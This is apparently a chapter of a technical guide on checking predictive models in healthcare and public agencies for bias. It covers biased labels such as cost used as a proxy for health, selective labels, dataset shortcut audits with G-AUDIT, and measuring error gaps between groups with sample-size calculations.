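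Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have made it 26.9%.

Much of the study did not depend on knowing how the developer had trained the algorithm:

| Step | What it required |
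|---|---|
| Finding that Black patients were sicker at the same score | Scores, race and health records |
| Simulating a fairer selection | The same |
| Finding that costs were similar at the same score | Scores, race and insurance claims |
| Establishing that cost was the label | Knowledge of what the developer trained the algorithm to predict |
| Comparing alternative labels | Patient records on which to train new models |
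| Correcting the commercial product | The manufacturer's data and training process |

A hospital with only the scores and its own records could therefore have found the disparity. It might also have suspected the cause, since the scores closely matched costs. But a close match would not prove that cost was the label, and the hospital itself could not have changed the label.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but used a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on past data, and the improved version had not yet reached hospitals when the study appeared.

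A later re-analysis also supported using the health label. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues estimated how much data a model needs to learn each group's characteristics, and treated a difference between groups as a warning about the label. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and White patients was 0.47 on their logarithmic scale when the label was total cost, and statistically indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions.

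The study by Gulamali and colleagues is weaker support than the manufacturer's replication. It used public data with the same three labels, probably the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released in place of the confidential records. Its method also measures how similar the high-risk patients in the two groups are, which does not establish that a label measures need. The method may help a developer narrow down a list of candidate labels.

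### When the choice of label is a policy decision

Two labels can accurately record different things, and the deployer then has to decide which one it cares about. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied how the US tax agency, the IRS, selects returns to audit. It focused on people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the estimates against records of self-reported race.

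The main IRS audit programme for these claimants looked for overclaimed credits. The researchers trained one model to predict overclaimed credits and another to predict all underreported tax. Each model selected the same share of claimants for audit as the IRS did.

| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
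| Model predicting overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Model predicting all underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the label from overclaimed credits to underreported tax reversed the disparity. Mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim led to large credit overclaims and were more common among Black claimants. The largest sums of underreported tax came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately non-Black.

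The change would make audits more expensive. Auditing a return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other returns claiming the credit. If the number of audits stayed the same, their total cost would rise almost tenfold, although the additional underreported tax detected would be worth far more than the increase. In the short term, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer of these claimants.

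### When only investigated or tested people have labels

An agency learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates, and a hospital learns whether a patient has a disease only if someone orders a test. Labels that exist only for people whom earlier decision-makers selected are called selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists published examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and financial auditing.

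Suppose two groups of benefit claimants, A and B, commit fraud at the same rate, but an agency investigates group B three times as often as group A. It picks claims at random within each group, and its investigators recognise every fraud in the claims they examine.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual frauds | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Claims investigated | 1,000 | 3,000 |
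| Frauds found | 50 | 150 |
| Frauds found per claimant | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Frauds found per investigation | 5% | 5% |

If the developer labels every uninvestigated claim "no fraud", the model learns to rate group B as three times as risky as group A, even if it has to infer the group from inputs such as postcodes. Test data labelled the same way won't reveal the error, because the predicted fraud rates of 0.5% for group A and 1.5% for group B match the recorded ones.

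The model's predictions then affect the next set of labels. Suppose the agency can afford to investigate 4,000 claims next year and picks those with the highest scores. If no other input predicts fraud, all 4,000 will come from group B. Investigators will find 200 frauds, as many as they found in both groups combined the year before, so managers will see no drop in performance. But the new records will show no fraud in group A, so a model retrained on them will be even more biased.

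Training only on investigated claims would solve the problem in this example, because the fraud rate among them is 5% in both groups. This approach can fail when investigators choose claims on suspicion. Suppose they investigate 1,000 claims in group A on strong evidence and find 200 frauds, but investigate 3,000 in group B on weak evidence and find 240. The model would learn a risk of 20% for group A and 8% for group B, although the true rate is still 5% in both. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) similarly concludes from a theoretical model that whether an algorithm inherits the bias of past decisions depends on the form of the bias and how the developer trains the algorithm.

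Medical datasets often label untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) note in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that many sepsis models define the disease by laboratory results, so patients without those results count as not having it. A model trained this way may give low scores to an undertested group, making doctors less likely to test its members in future.

Chang and colleagues simulated patients whose true condition they knew, so they could measure errors that would not show up in hospital records. When doctors undertested the higher-risk group, the model ranked that group's patients by risk less accurately than the other group's. Undertesting the lower-risk group barely changed the gap between groups, because that group had fewer cases to miss. The gap also grew when the signs of disease differed between groups, as heart attack symptoms can between women and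 men. If the groups had identical inputs and disease risk, the model could not tell them apart and no gap appeared, although it would still underestimate everyone's risk.

The researchers also examined a widely used dataset from a Boston hospital, with 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were less likely to receive several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. The patients' needs may have differed, so this does not prove undertesting, but anyone who trains a model on those records has a reason to check for it.

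One remedy is to give more weight to cases from groups that investigators rarely checked. In the fraud example, each investigated claim counts as 10 claims in group A and 3.33 in group B, so the weighted total is 500 frauds in each group. This works because the agency chose claims at random and knows the probability that each would be chosen. If it investigates only one in 1,000 claims of some type, each investigated claim counts as 1,000, so a single fraud can distort the estimate.

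If the agency never investigates a type of claim, there are no labeled examples of it to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for selective labels often fail, even when the records contain all the relevant information.

The most dependable remedy is to investigate or test some people at random. Elzayn and colleagues could compare labels because the IRS had audited nearly 72,000 randomly selected taxpayers. A smaller agency needs far fewer cases, since randomly investigating 1,000 claims in each group would estimate a fraud rate of about 5% to within roughly 1.4 percentage points. These investigations burden honest claimants, so the agency should run no more than it needs.

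### A procedure for checking a label

The check has five steps. Suppose a clinic is considering a model to find patients with depression, and the developer used antidepressant prescriptions as the label.

| Step | Example | What goes wrong without an independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the intended quantity | The patient has depression | The clinic can still define it, but cannot check whether the definition works in practice |
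| 2. Write down the label exactly | A doctor prescribed an antidepressant within a year | The wording shows what the developer recorded, but not how closely it tracks depression |
| 3. List who could have one without the other | Patients with depression who never saw a doctor or who chose therapy; patients who took the drug for pain | The list remains a set of guesses, with no way to count the people in each category |
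| 4. Compare the two by group | Interview a random sample of patients from each group and compare the results at equal scores | The comparison is impossible, and good accuracy on the label may give false reassurance |
| 5. Retrain or reject | Retrain on the interview results, or do not use the model | Nobody can tell whether a new label is better or has a different fault |

In the third step, it helps to ask who had discretion. Alderman and colleagues advise dataset makers to highlight labels that depended on individual judgment, stand in for something else, or have shown bias in earlier work. Staff who do the work often know of other cases. A receptionist may know which patients cannot get appointments, and a fraud investigator may know which offices refer every late form.

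For the fourth step, suppose the clinic interviews patients whom the model gave a risk of 20–30%. About 25% of both the native speakers and the patients who need an interpreter had received a prescription, so the model looks fair. But in the interviews, the clinic finds depression in 28% of the native speakers and 42% of the patients who need an interpreter. The label therefore misses far more illness in the second group, and the clinic should not use these scores to decide whom to help.

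An independent measure can only check a label if it doesn't have the same flaw. Recorded diagnoses would be a poor check in this case, because patients who rarely see a doctor lack diagnoses as well as prescriptions. The Obermeyer study's measure of chronic conditions may have the same flaw. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness than White patients, the true disparity was larger than the study found, and a model trained to predict diagnosed conditions would still underestimate Black patients' need.

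Often there is no good measure to check the labels against. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) explains that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups comes from biased labels or a real difference in health. It suggests consulting specialists, re-examining a subset of records in detail, comparing the label with other health outcomes, or running a dedicated experiment.

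Each substitute has limits. Specialists who re-read records cannot find symptoms that nobody wrote down, and two imperfect outcomes may agree because the same barrier affects both. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new statistical methods for estimating a system's performance from data shaped by earlier human decisions. These methods can make better use of existing records, but a random sample gives more direct evidence about people whom those decisions overlooked.

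If the check finds a serious mismatch, the deployer should ask the supplier to retrain the model on a better label and then repeat the comparison. If the supplier cannot do this, the deployer should reject the model for that purpose. If no independent measure is available, the decision should depend on the harm a wrong score could cause. A clinic might reasonably use an unverified score to offer extra appointments while keeping every other route to care open, but a benefits agency should not use one to stop payments.

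## Auditing a dataset for shortcuts

A model can learn to predict a label from something irrelevant, even when every label is correct. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a model that predicted people's gender from photographs of their eyes and relied mainly on mascara. A dataset audit checks for such shortcuts before anyone trains or buys a model. The full audit requires the data, but the first steps need only tables of counts, which a supplier can share without handing over any records.

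### Counting by group, site, device and label

The auditor begins by counting the labels for each value of everything recorded about a case, including the patient's group, the hospital, the device, the year and properties of the file such as image size. Take a dataset of 1,000 skin images from two hospitals:

| | Malignant | Benign | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 100 | 80% |
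| Hospital B | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Both | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Although the totals are balanced, a model that only recognises the hospital, perhaps from its camera, can be right 80% of the time by predicting "malignant" for hospital A and "benign" for hospital B. The same rule is right 20% of the time where the pattern reverses and images that look like hospital A's are mostly benign.

This kind of shortcut harms some groups more than others if the groups attend different hospitals. Suppose 60 of the 500 patients with cancer have dark skin, and 50 of those 60 went to hospital B. The hospital rule detects cancer in 10 of the 60 (17%), but in 390 of the other 440 (89%). The rule doesn't use skin colour, and counting patients by skin colour alone would not reveal the problem, so the auditor has to count them by group, site and label together.

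Some associations in a dataset are legitimate. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* explains that the mix of slide scanners should not depend on patients' age, whereas the mix of diagnoses may. It recommends comparing the dataset with the population the system is meant for. If melanoma is more common in older people at the clinic that will use the system, the data should show the same pattern by a similar margin.

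Counting one attribute at a time can miss a shortcut that depends on two. If hospital A photographs malignant moles with its new camera and benign ones with its old camera, and hospital B does the reverse, each hospital and each type of camera may have equal numbers of malignant and benign images. But the diagnosis can be predicted from the hospital and camera together. Auditors can catch this by treating each pairing of hospital and camera as a single attribute, although the number of possible pairings grows quickly as more attributes are considered.

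It is also hard to tell from counts which imbalance matters most when a dataset has dozens of attributes, and counts cannot show whether a model could recognise an attribute from its inputs.

### Utility: what an attribute reveals about the label

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing), a method that addresses both problems. It measures how much each attribute reveals about the label (its utility) and how well a model can recover the attribute from the input (its detectability). According to ICT Health, the study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier method, designed for medical images, on skin photographs. G-AUDIT extends that method to text and tables.

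Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, measures how uncertain someone is about the label before learning anything else about the case. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once they know the attribute. For a yes-or-no label with a share p of positive cases, the entropy in bits is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

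In the example, half the images are malignant, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Within each hospital the split is 80 to 20, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The utility of the hospital is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. It would be zero if both hospitals had the same share of malignant images, and 1 bit if hospital A had supplied all the malignant images. Even a utility of 0.28 bits is enough to raise the accuracy of a guess from 50% to 80%.

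Mutual information tends to be above zero by chance, especially for attributes with many categories. If 1,000 images came from 300 clinics, many clinics would have only malignant or only benign images by chance. G-AUDIT adjusts for this and for differences in entropy, so an auditor can rank attributes as different as hospital code, age band and camera type on the same scale.

Calculating utility requires only labels and attributes, not a model. A deployer with label counts by site and scanner from a supplier can therefore do this half of the audit in a spreadsheet.

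### Detectability: whether a model could recognise the attribute

A model usually receives the image but not the hospital code. It can exploit the hospital only if the image contains some trace of it. G-AUDIT tests for a trace by training a separate network, or another predictor, to guess the attribute from the input. A procedure called cross-validation ensures that the predictor never guesses about a case it has already seen:

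1. Divide the dataset into equal parts, typically three.
2. Set one part aside and train a predictor of the attribute on the others.
3. Record the predictor's guesses for the part set aside.
4. Repeat until every case has a guess, then calculate the mutual information between the guesses and the true attribute.

Every case thus contributes to the result, which matters when a shortcut affects only a small part of the data. Repeated images of the same patient can still make the test unreliable, because the predictor may rely on features specific to that patient. Pavlak and colleagues removed repeated images of the same lesion from their dataset, which left 7,387 of the 10,015 images.

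A correlation between attribute and label can also make the attribute appear visible in the images when it is not. Suppose images from the two hospitals look exactly alike. A network that can recognise cancer could still name the correct hospital 80% of the time by answering "A" for malignant images and "B" for benign ones.

Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with an "invisible artifact", a made-up attribute they assigned to each image without changing the image itself. They varied how strongly the attribute correlated with the diagnosis. Networks predicted the attribute well above chance once the correlation was reasonably strong, but the effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for the diagnosis.

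G-AUDIT controls for the diagnosis by training separate predictors for malignant and benign images. With three parts and two labels, the example needs six predictors. If nothing in the images reveals the hospital, a predictor for the malignant images does best by always answering "A". It is right in 80% of cases, but a constant answer contains no information about the hospital, so the measured detectability is zero.

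This control reduces the test's sensitivity only slightly. In another experiment, Pavlak and colleagues added progressively fainter random noise to images. The controlled test still detected noise so faint that networks could only partly distinguish the altered images from the originals. At a tenth of that noise level, the test detected nothing, and the networks did no better than chance.

### Why the direction of cause matters

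Separating cases by label is right when the label affects the input, the way cancer affects the appearance of skin, but wrong when the input affects the label, such as when a patient's condition affects whether the patient dies.

In a hypothetical group of 100 intensive-care patients, 20 have trauma wounds, 20 have a severe infection, and 4 have both, so the two conditions are unrelated. If everyone with either condition dies and the rest survive, there are 36 deaths. Among those who died, only 4 of the 20 patients with trauma had an infection, compared with all 16 patients without trauma. An auditor who looked only at the deaths would conclude that infection records can be used to predict trauma, although they have no predictive value in the full dataset. Statisticians call the outcome in such a case a collider. For data of this type, G-AUDIT trains its predictors on all cases together.

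The direction can depend on how the developer obtained the label. A biopsy result records a disease that changed the image, but a radiologist's opinion is based on the image. Similarly, a false statement in a benefit claim is a result of fraud, whereas a penalty is an inspector's response to the claim. Clinicians or caseworkers can often settle the direction. If they can't, the auditor can calculate G-AUDIT's measures both ways.

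Utility and detectability have to be read together:

| | Hard to recover from the input | Easy to recover from the input |
|---|---|---|
| Low utility | Little risk of a shortcut | A model could recognise the attribute but would gain little from it |
| High utility | A model would gain from the attribute but probably cannot recognise it | Highest risk, unless the attribute has a proper connection with the label |

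### Estimating the worst-case loss with a planted marker

The scores rank the attributes within a dataset, but no passing score applies to every dataset, and an auditor cannot tell from a utility of 0.28 how many diagnoses a model would get wrong. G-AUDIT therefore includes an experiment in which the auditor plants a shortcut.

The auditor adds an artificial marker that any model can recognise, such as a watermark in a fixed position on an image, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table. At first, the marker appears on every malignant image and no benign ones. The auditor then weakens the link by removing the marker from some malignant images and adding it to some benign ones. In the example, changing 100 images of each kind would reproduce the hospital's utility of 0.28 bits.

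For each strength of the link between the marker and the label, the auditor trains a diagnostic model and tests it on two sets of images. In the first set, the marker has the same relationship with the label as in training. In the second, every benign image has the marker and no malignant image does. The difference in performance is the loss from relying on the marker. To judge a real attribute, the auditor finds the marker with the same utility and uses its loss as the estimate.

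The researchers measure this loss in AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen ill patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A loss of 0.2, for example, would lower a model's AUC from 0.9 to 0.7, so it would score the healthy patient higher in 30 of every 100 pairs instead of 10. The loss can be larger when the marker and label are more strongly linked in training.

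This is an approximate upper limit, not a forecast. The marker is perfectly visible, whereas a real camera may leave only a faint trace. The second test is also harsher than conditions in almost any real clinic, because the marker points to the wrong answer in every case. In the reversed two-hospital example, the hospital still points to the right diagnosis for one image in five.

The evidence that the two scores predict harm comes mainly from planted artifacts. Pavlak and colleagues tried 36 combinations of artifact and strength of association, and their test detected the artifact in 32. The four misses all involved very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic models. Artifacts with higher utility generally caused larger performance losses, and among artifacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage. With heavier, clearly visible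 compression, a strong enough association pushed diagnostic models below an AUC of 0.5 on the reversed test, which is worse than guessing.

These results support using the scores to decide what to investigate first. They are less informative about natural attributes, which occur together and which auditors cannot add or remove as cleanly.

### Results on skin images

The largest published image audit covered 25,331 skin images. The candidate attributes were age, sex, body location, skin colour, year of collection, and image height and width. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports that image height, image width and year carried the highest risk.

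Image size can indicate which clinic an image came from, and so help a model predict cancer, because clinics use different cameras and see different patients. ICT Health describes skin images from a clinic for patients at high risk of cancer and from a general practice, which used different cameras. One of the clinics also regularly placed rulers beside lesions to track their growth. A model that has learned to associate cancer with a ruler or a good camera may fail on a smartphone photograph.

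Standardising the image sizes did not remove the signature. The researchers shrank or stretched every image to 224 by 224 pixels before training, so the networks could not read the original size directly. They must have inferred it from other traces, perhaps distortion or the look of images from a particular camera.

Skin colour was detectable but had almost no utility. Knowing a patient's skin colour hardly helps a model guess the diagnosis in this dataset, so skin colour is an unlikely shortcut. The model may still work less well on dark skin. A dataset with only 20 images of dark skin, 10 malignant and 10 benign, could have a utility of exactly zero for skin colour and still contain far too few examples of dark skin, so the headcounts described earlier are still necessary.

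The ranking is also specific to the dataset that produced it. In the smaller collection that Pavlak and colleagues audited, the site the images came from caused the most concern, followed by skin colour, then rulers and ink marks. A supplier that has adapted or extended a public dataset should therefore audit its own version.

### Results on clinical notes and intensive-care records

The text audit used notes from Johns Hopkins Medicine. The task was to distinguish stigmatising language, such as "claims" used to doubt a patient's account, from neutral uses, such as insurance claims. Each example contained a trigger word with ten words on either side. The researchers trained predictors to recover the patient's sex and race and the clinical specialty from these passages.

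The Jerusalem Post reports that clinical specialty carried the highest risk, above sex and race for several of the tasks. An auditor who checked only legally protected characteristics would have missed this risk. Specialty can still lead to differences between groups. For example, a model that learned to associate obstetrics notes with a lower rate of stigmatising language would miss more of it in notes about women.

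The audit of intensive-care records concerned a model for predicting death. Possible shortcuts included ethnicity, type of insurance, treatments such as ventilation, and whether certain measurements were missing. The researchers report finding subtle risks in these records too with G-AUDIT, but interpreting them takes clinical knowledge. Ventilation is a sign of severe illness, so a model may reasonably use it, although hospitals differ in how readily they ventilate patients. A missing blood test may mean that a doctor had no reason to worry, or that the ward was short of staff. Using a patient's insurance to predict death is much harder to defend.

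In tabular data, the model can see any attribute that has its own input column. If the developer has deleted that column, the detectability test shows whether the remaining columns still reveal the attribute. The G-AUDIT study compared six kinds of predictor for this test, from simple regression to neural networks. A benefits agency could use the same test to check whether its other columns reveal which office handled a claim or which version of the form was used. ICT Health reports that the researchers expect the method to become usable outside healthcare.

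### What recovering race from X-rays implies

The best-known result on detectability concerns race. According to Pavlak and colleagues, Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' racial identity from medical images with a high AUC, although nobody expected the images to preserve that information. Related work found that chest X-ray networks may encode race internally.

Deleting the race field does not prevent a model from using race. If race and the label are correlated in the training data, for instance because a hospital with mostly Black patients supplied most of the pneumonia cases, a model may still be able to use that association.

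But the finding does not show that any particular diagnostic model uses race, or that it makes more errors for one group. The researchers trained their models to predict race, whereas training a model to find pneumonia encourages it to use race only if race helps predict the label. The finding also does not show which information in the images made race predictable. Equipment, image processing or patterns of illness could each contribute if they differ between racial groups.

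Testing the trained model is a more direct way to find out whether it uses race. *AI alignment in medical imaging* describes a method that generates versions of chest X-rays with the patient's race altered and checks whether a model's predictions change. On artificial data, the method flagged 96.1% of biased models but also 22.0% of fair ones. If one model in five were biased, nearly half of the flagged models would be fair.

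Tests for attributes encoded inside a model can be even less reliable. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in the internal representations of medical images, includes several detectors that reported a shortcut every time they ran on data that had none. Anyone who uses such a detector should first run it on data with the attribute randomly shuffled, and discard the detector if it still reports a problem.

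### What an audit can miss

An audit can examine only what someone has recorded. The attribute list for the 25,331 skin images did not include rulers, so the audit could not have ranked them, however many images contained one. Pavlak and colleagues could include rulers and ink marks because other researchers had annotated them. Race is often missing as well. Carey's *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias* cites a review of 23 public chest X-ray datasets that found race or ethnicity was reported only 17% of the time.

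Broad categories hide problems too. *SHORTKIT-ML* divided patients in one chest X-ray dataset into White and non-White because some groups were small, and warns that this may conceal patterns specific to one group. An auditor can find some unrecorded attributes by looking through a few hundred images or forms from each site and noting what differs. The staff who produced them can often explain the differences.

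A high score may also reflect a legitimate connection. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and location on the body out of their ranking because these are clinically relevant to skin cancer. This is reasonable when looking for shortcuts, but a dataset can exaggerate a real connection. If melanoma is twice as common in patients over 70 as in younger patients at the deployer's clinic, but ten times as common in the training data, a model may rely too heavily on age and miss the disease in younger people. For each attribute set aside as legitimate, the auditor should record who made that decision and compare the size of the association in the dataset with local figures.

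High scores on both measures do not prove that a model will exploit an irrelevant attribute. Some models do, such as one described in The Jerusalem Post that had learned to associate clinicians' ink marks with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives when an image showed them. But *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) found a different result for computer-generated answer options in material for training language models. In some subject areas, a classifier found a real statistical trace that distinguished authentic answers, but this trace made no measurable difference to how much the trained models relied on the shortcut. The paper recommends following a low-compute screening test with an experiment on the model where computing resources allow.

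*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) presents OSCAR, one such follow-up for images. OSCAR compares the image regions that matter most to the audited model with those that matter to two other models: one trained to recognise the sensitive attribute, and a reference model with reduced bias. A statistical test then indicates whether the audited model relies on the shortcut, and where in the image. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that OSCAR combines its results across the whole dataset. If a model relies on rulers in some images and ink marks in others, a combined map may not show them as separate shortcuts.

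A developer can correct the data before having proof. In the two-hospital example, adding 300 benign images from hospital A and 300 malignant ones from hospital B would give each hospital 400 of each diagnosis and reduce the utility to zero. If no more images are available, the developer could keep 100 of each diagnosis from each hospital, but this would discard 600 of the 1,000 images. Cropping out rulers is easier, but the camera may still reveal the hospital, so the developer should repeat the detectability test afterwards.

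The test data need the same audit, since a shortcut that also holds there will go unnoticed. A buyer who suspects that the model uses the hospital as a shortcut can ask for results on malignant images from hospital B and benign images from hospital A, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

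## Measuring errors group by group

Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with suitable test cases can measure how often it is wrong for each group of people. The calculations are simple, but small groups rarely have enough cases for a firm answer, and two sensible measures of error can lead to opposite conclusions. The procedure below is for models that predict a label, such as risk scores and image classifiers, and language models need different tests.

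### Deciding what to test before seeing the results

Before running the model, the tester should write down which groups to compare, which error does the most harm, and how large a gap the deployer will accept. Someone who looks at the results first can usually find one way of dividing people that makes the model look fair and another that makes it look biased.

Sex, age and ethnicity are the usual starting points. A description of the training data suggests other groups and tells the tester where to spend a limited number of cases:

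| Known about the training data | Whom to test |
|---|---|
| Only 40 women over 75 had the condition | Women over 75 |
| The label depends on a blood test that some patients rarely get | Those patients, using an independent diagnosis |
| One hospital supplied most of the scans showing disease | Ill patients from other hospitals and healthy patients from that one |
| The developer dropped everyone without a follow-up visit | People who miss appointments or move often |
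| All the benefit claims predate a change in the rules | Claimants affected by the change |

Facts about where the data came from are useful in the same way. *CheXclusion* (2020), an early study of bias in chest X-ray models, used three public datasets. One came from an emergency department, one from a hospital with many specialist referrals, and one from a hospital that treats more complicated cases. If a model was trained only on data from the third, the tester has reason to check it on routine patients.

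*Benchmarking bias* (Heming, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing by equipment, hospital department and anatomy as well. It reports that a chest X-ray model's sensitivity differed by 23% between two types of X-ray machine. A mammography model did worse on dense breast tissue, which is more common in Asian and Black women. If a developer adjusted the scores by race, Asian and Black women with less dense tissue would get more false positives, and the model would still miss cancers in White women with dense tissue. A tester who finds a racial gap in such a model should therefore repeat the comparison by breast density.

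Combining two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups already produces 40 groups, so the tester should name the few combinations that there is reason to worry about.

Which error does the most harm depends on how the model is used. If a hospital uses a model to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy wait longest, so sensitivity matters most. The tester still has to report how often the model flags healthy patients as ill. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives results by age for a model tested on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The model detected 92% of positive cases in patients over 65, more than in either younger group, but it also wrongly flagged 90% of the negative cases in patients over 65.

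Converting percentages into numbers of people helps in setting the acceptable gap. Suppose a hospital screens 20,000 members of a group each year and 5% of them, or 1,000 people, are ill. A gap of five percentage points in sensitivity then means 50 more missed patients a year.

The tester compares this limit with the 95% confidence interval of the measured gap, which is roughly the range of true gaps compatible with the data. The model passes if the whole interval is below the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. Any other result is inconclusive. For example, if the limit is five percentage points and the model detects 180 of 200 ill patients in group A and 172 of 200 in group B, the gap is four points, but its interval runs from about −2 to 10, so the result is inconclusive. Testers often report such a result as "no significant difference", which readers may mistake for evidence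 that the model works equally well for both groups.

### Assembling the test data

*Avoiding algorithmic bias* (2023), the AI and Digital Regulations Service's guidance for developers of health technology in Great Britain, recommends using data that represent the intended patients and contain enough information on each group of interest. It also recommends testing on systems not used in development. This is good practice, not a legal duty. Records that the developer set aside at random do not meet the testing recommendation, because they come from the same hospitals as the training data.

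Many datasets contain several images or claims per person. Records from the same person resemble one another, so 500 X-rays of 100 people are less informative than one X-ray each of 500 people. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring this. They shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance, and tested for gaps at the 5% level. Of their comparisons of false positive rates, 52% looked significant when they treated every X-ray as independent, compared with 5% when they resampled by patient.

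To resample by patient, a program draws patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many patients as the original. It includes all of each patient's images and recalculates the gap. The program repeats this process 1,000 times, and the range of the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Combining data from different hospitals can also create misleading gaps between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models and compared racial groups by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. Forty models had a significant gap when all hospitals were combined, but none did within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. All the Hispanic patients came from one of these hospitals and most of the Asian patients from the other, so comparing racial groups in the combined data partly meant comparing hospitals.

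Age differences can distort comparisons in the same way. Within hospitals, 59 of the models had a significant AUC gap between patients with different types of insurance, but none did when the researchers compared patients in the same age band. One reason is that patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, are older than the rest. Splitting patients by age also made the groups smaller, so gaps were harder to detect. Both comparisons are worth making, because the unadjusted gap shows how a hospital's patients will fare and the comparison within age bands helps explain that gap.

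### When nobody recorded the group

Records of group membership are often incomplete, and the gaps are rarely random. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital that recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care. About 100,000 X-rays therefore lack this information, and a test of errors by race leaves out patients who went only to the emergency department.

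The most direct remedy is to ask people which group they belong to. Some will decline, and if they are the ones who distrust the hospital, the test will cover only the more trusting members of each group. Some will not fit the categories on the form. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that the race people report can vary with age, social position and how long they have lived in a culture.

Testers can also link records to another register that contains the information, using an identity number or a name and date of birth. Links fail more often for people who have changed their name or whose names appear in several spellings, which probably affects migrants and married women most. A false link records someone under another person's ethnicity. Testers should report how many records found no match and check whether the model's scores differ between matched and unmatched people.

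If neither method is possible, testers can estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses. Suppose half the people with a certain surname belong to group A and half to group B, and a certain neighbourhood is home to 1 in 1,000 group A members and 4 in 1,000 group B members. If surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, someone with that surname who lives there has a 4/(1 + 4) = 80% chance of belonging to group B.

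Estimates of ethnicity based on surnames and addresses are poor for people who took a spouse's surname and for people in mixed neighbourhoods. If the tester assigns everyone with a probability of at least 80% to group B, that group will be mostly people from segregated neighbourhoods. If the model does worse there for some other reason, such as old equipment at the local clinic, the test will exaggerate the gap for group B as a whole. Random errors, by contrast, make gaps look smaller. Weighting each person by the probability avoids the cut-off but doesn't remove every error. The tester should therefore ask a random sample of a few hundred people for their ethnicity and compare the answers with the estimates. Nobody should enter an estimate in a person's record as a fact.

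### How many cases a test needs

Only people who have the condition count towards sensitivity, so the number of true cases limits the test. For two groups with equal numbers of true cases, each group needs approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities in the two groups. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a gap when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power, the probability of detecting a real gap, at 80%. For sensitivities of 90% and 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 true cases per group.

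If the condition affects 5% of people and the group makes up 10% of patients, only one patient in 200 is a true case from that group. The tester then needs about 40,000 patients:

| Sensitivities to tell apart | True cases per group | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 | 12,000 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 40,000 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | 136,000 |

These totals are slightly too high, because the larger group would supply far more true cases than the comparison needs. Allowing for this, about 135 true cases from the smaller group would be enough to tell 90% from 80%, which would require about 27,000 patients.

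Errors are even harder to measure by group for rare diseases. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) reports that the test set of a Vietnamese chest X-ray collection contains between 3 and 19 cases of each of its five rarest findings. Dividing those cases by sex or age leaves even fewer in each group.

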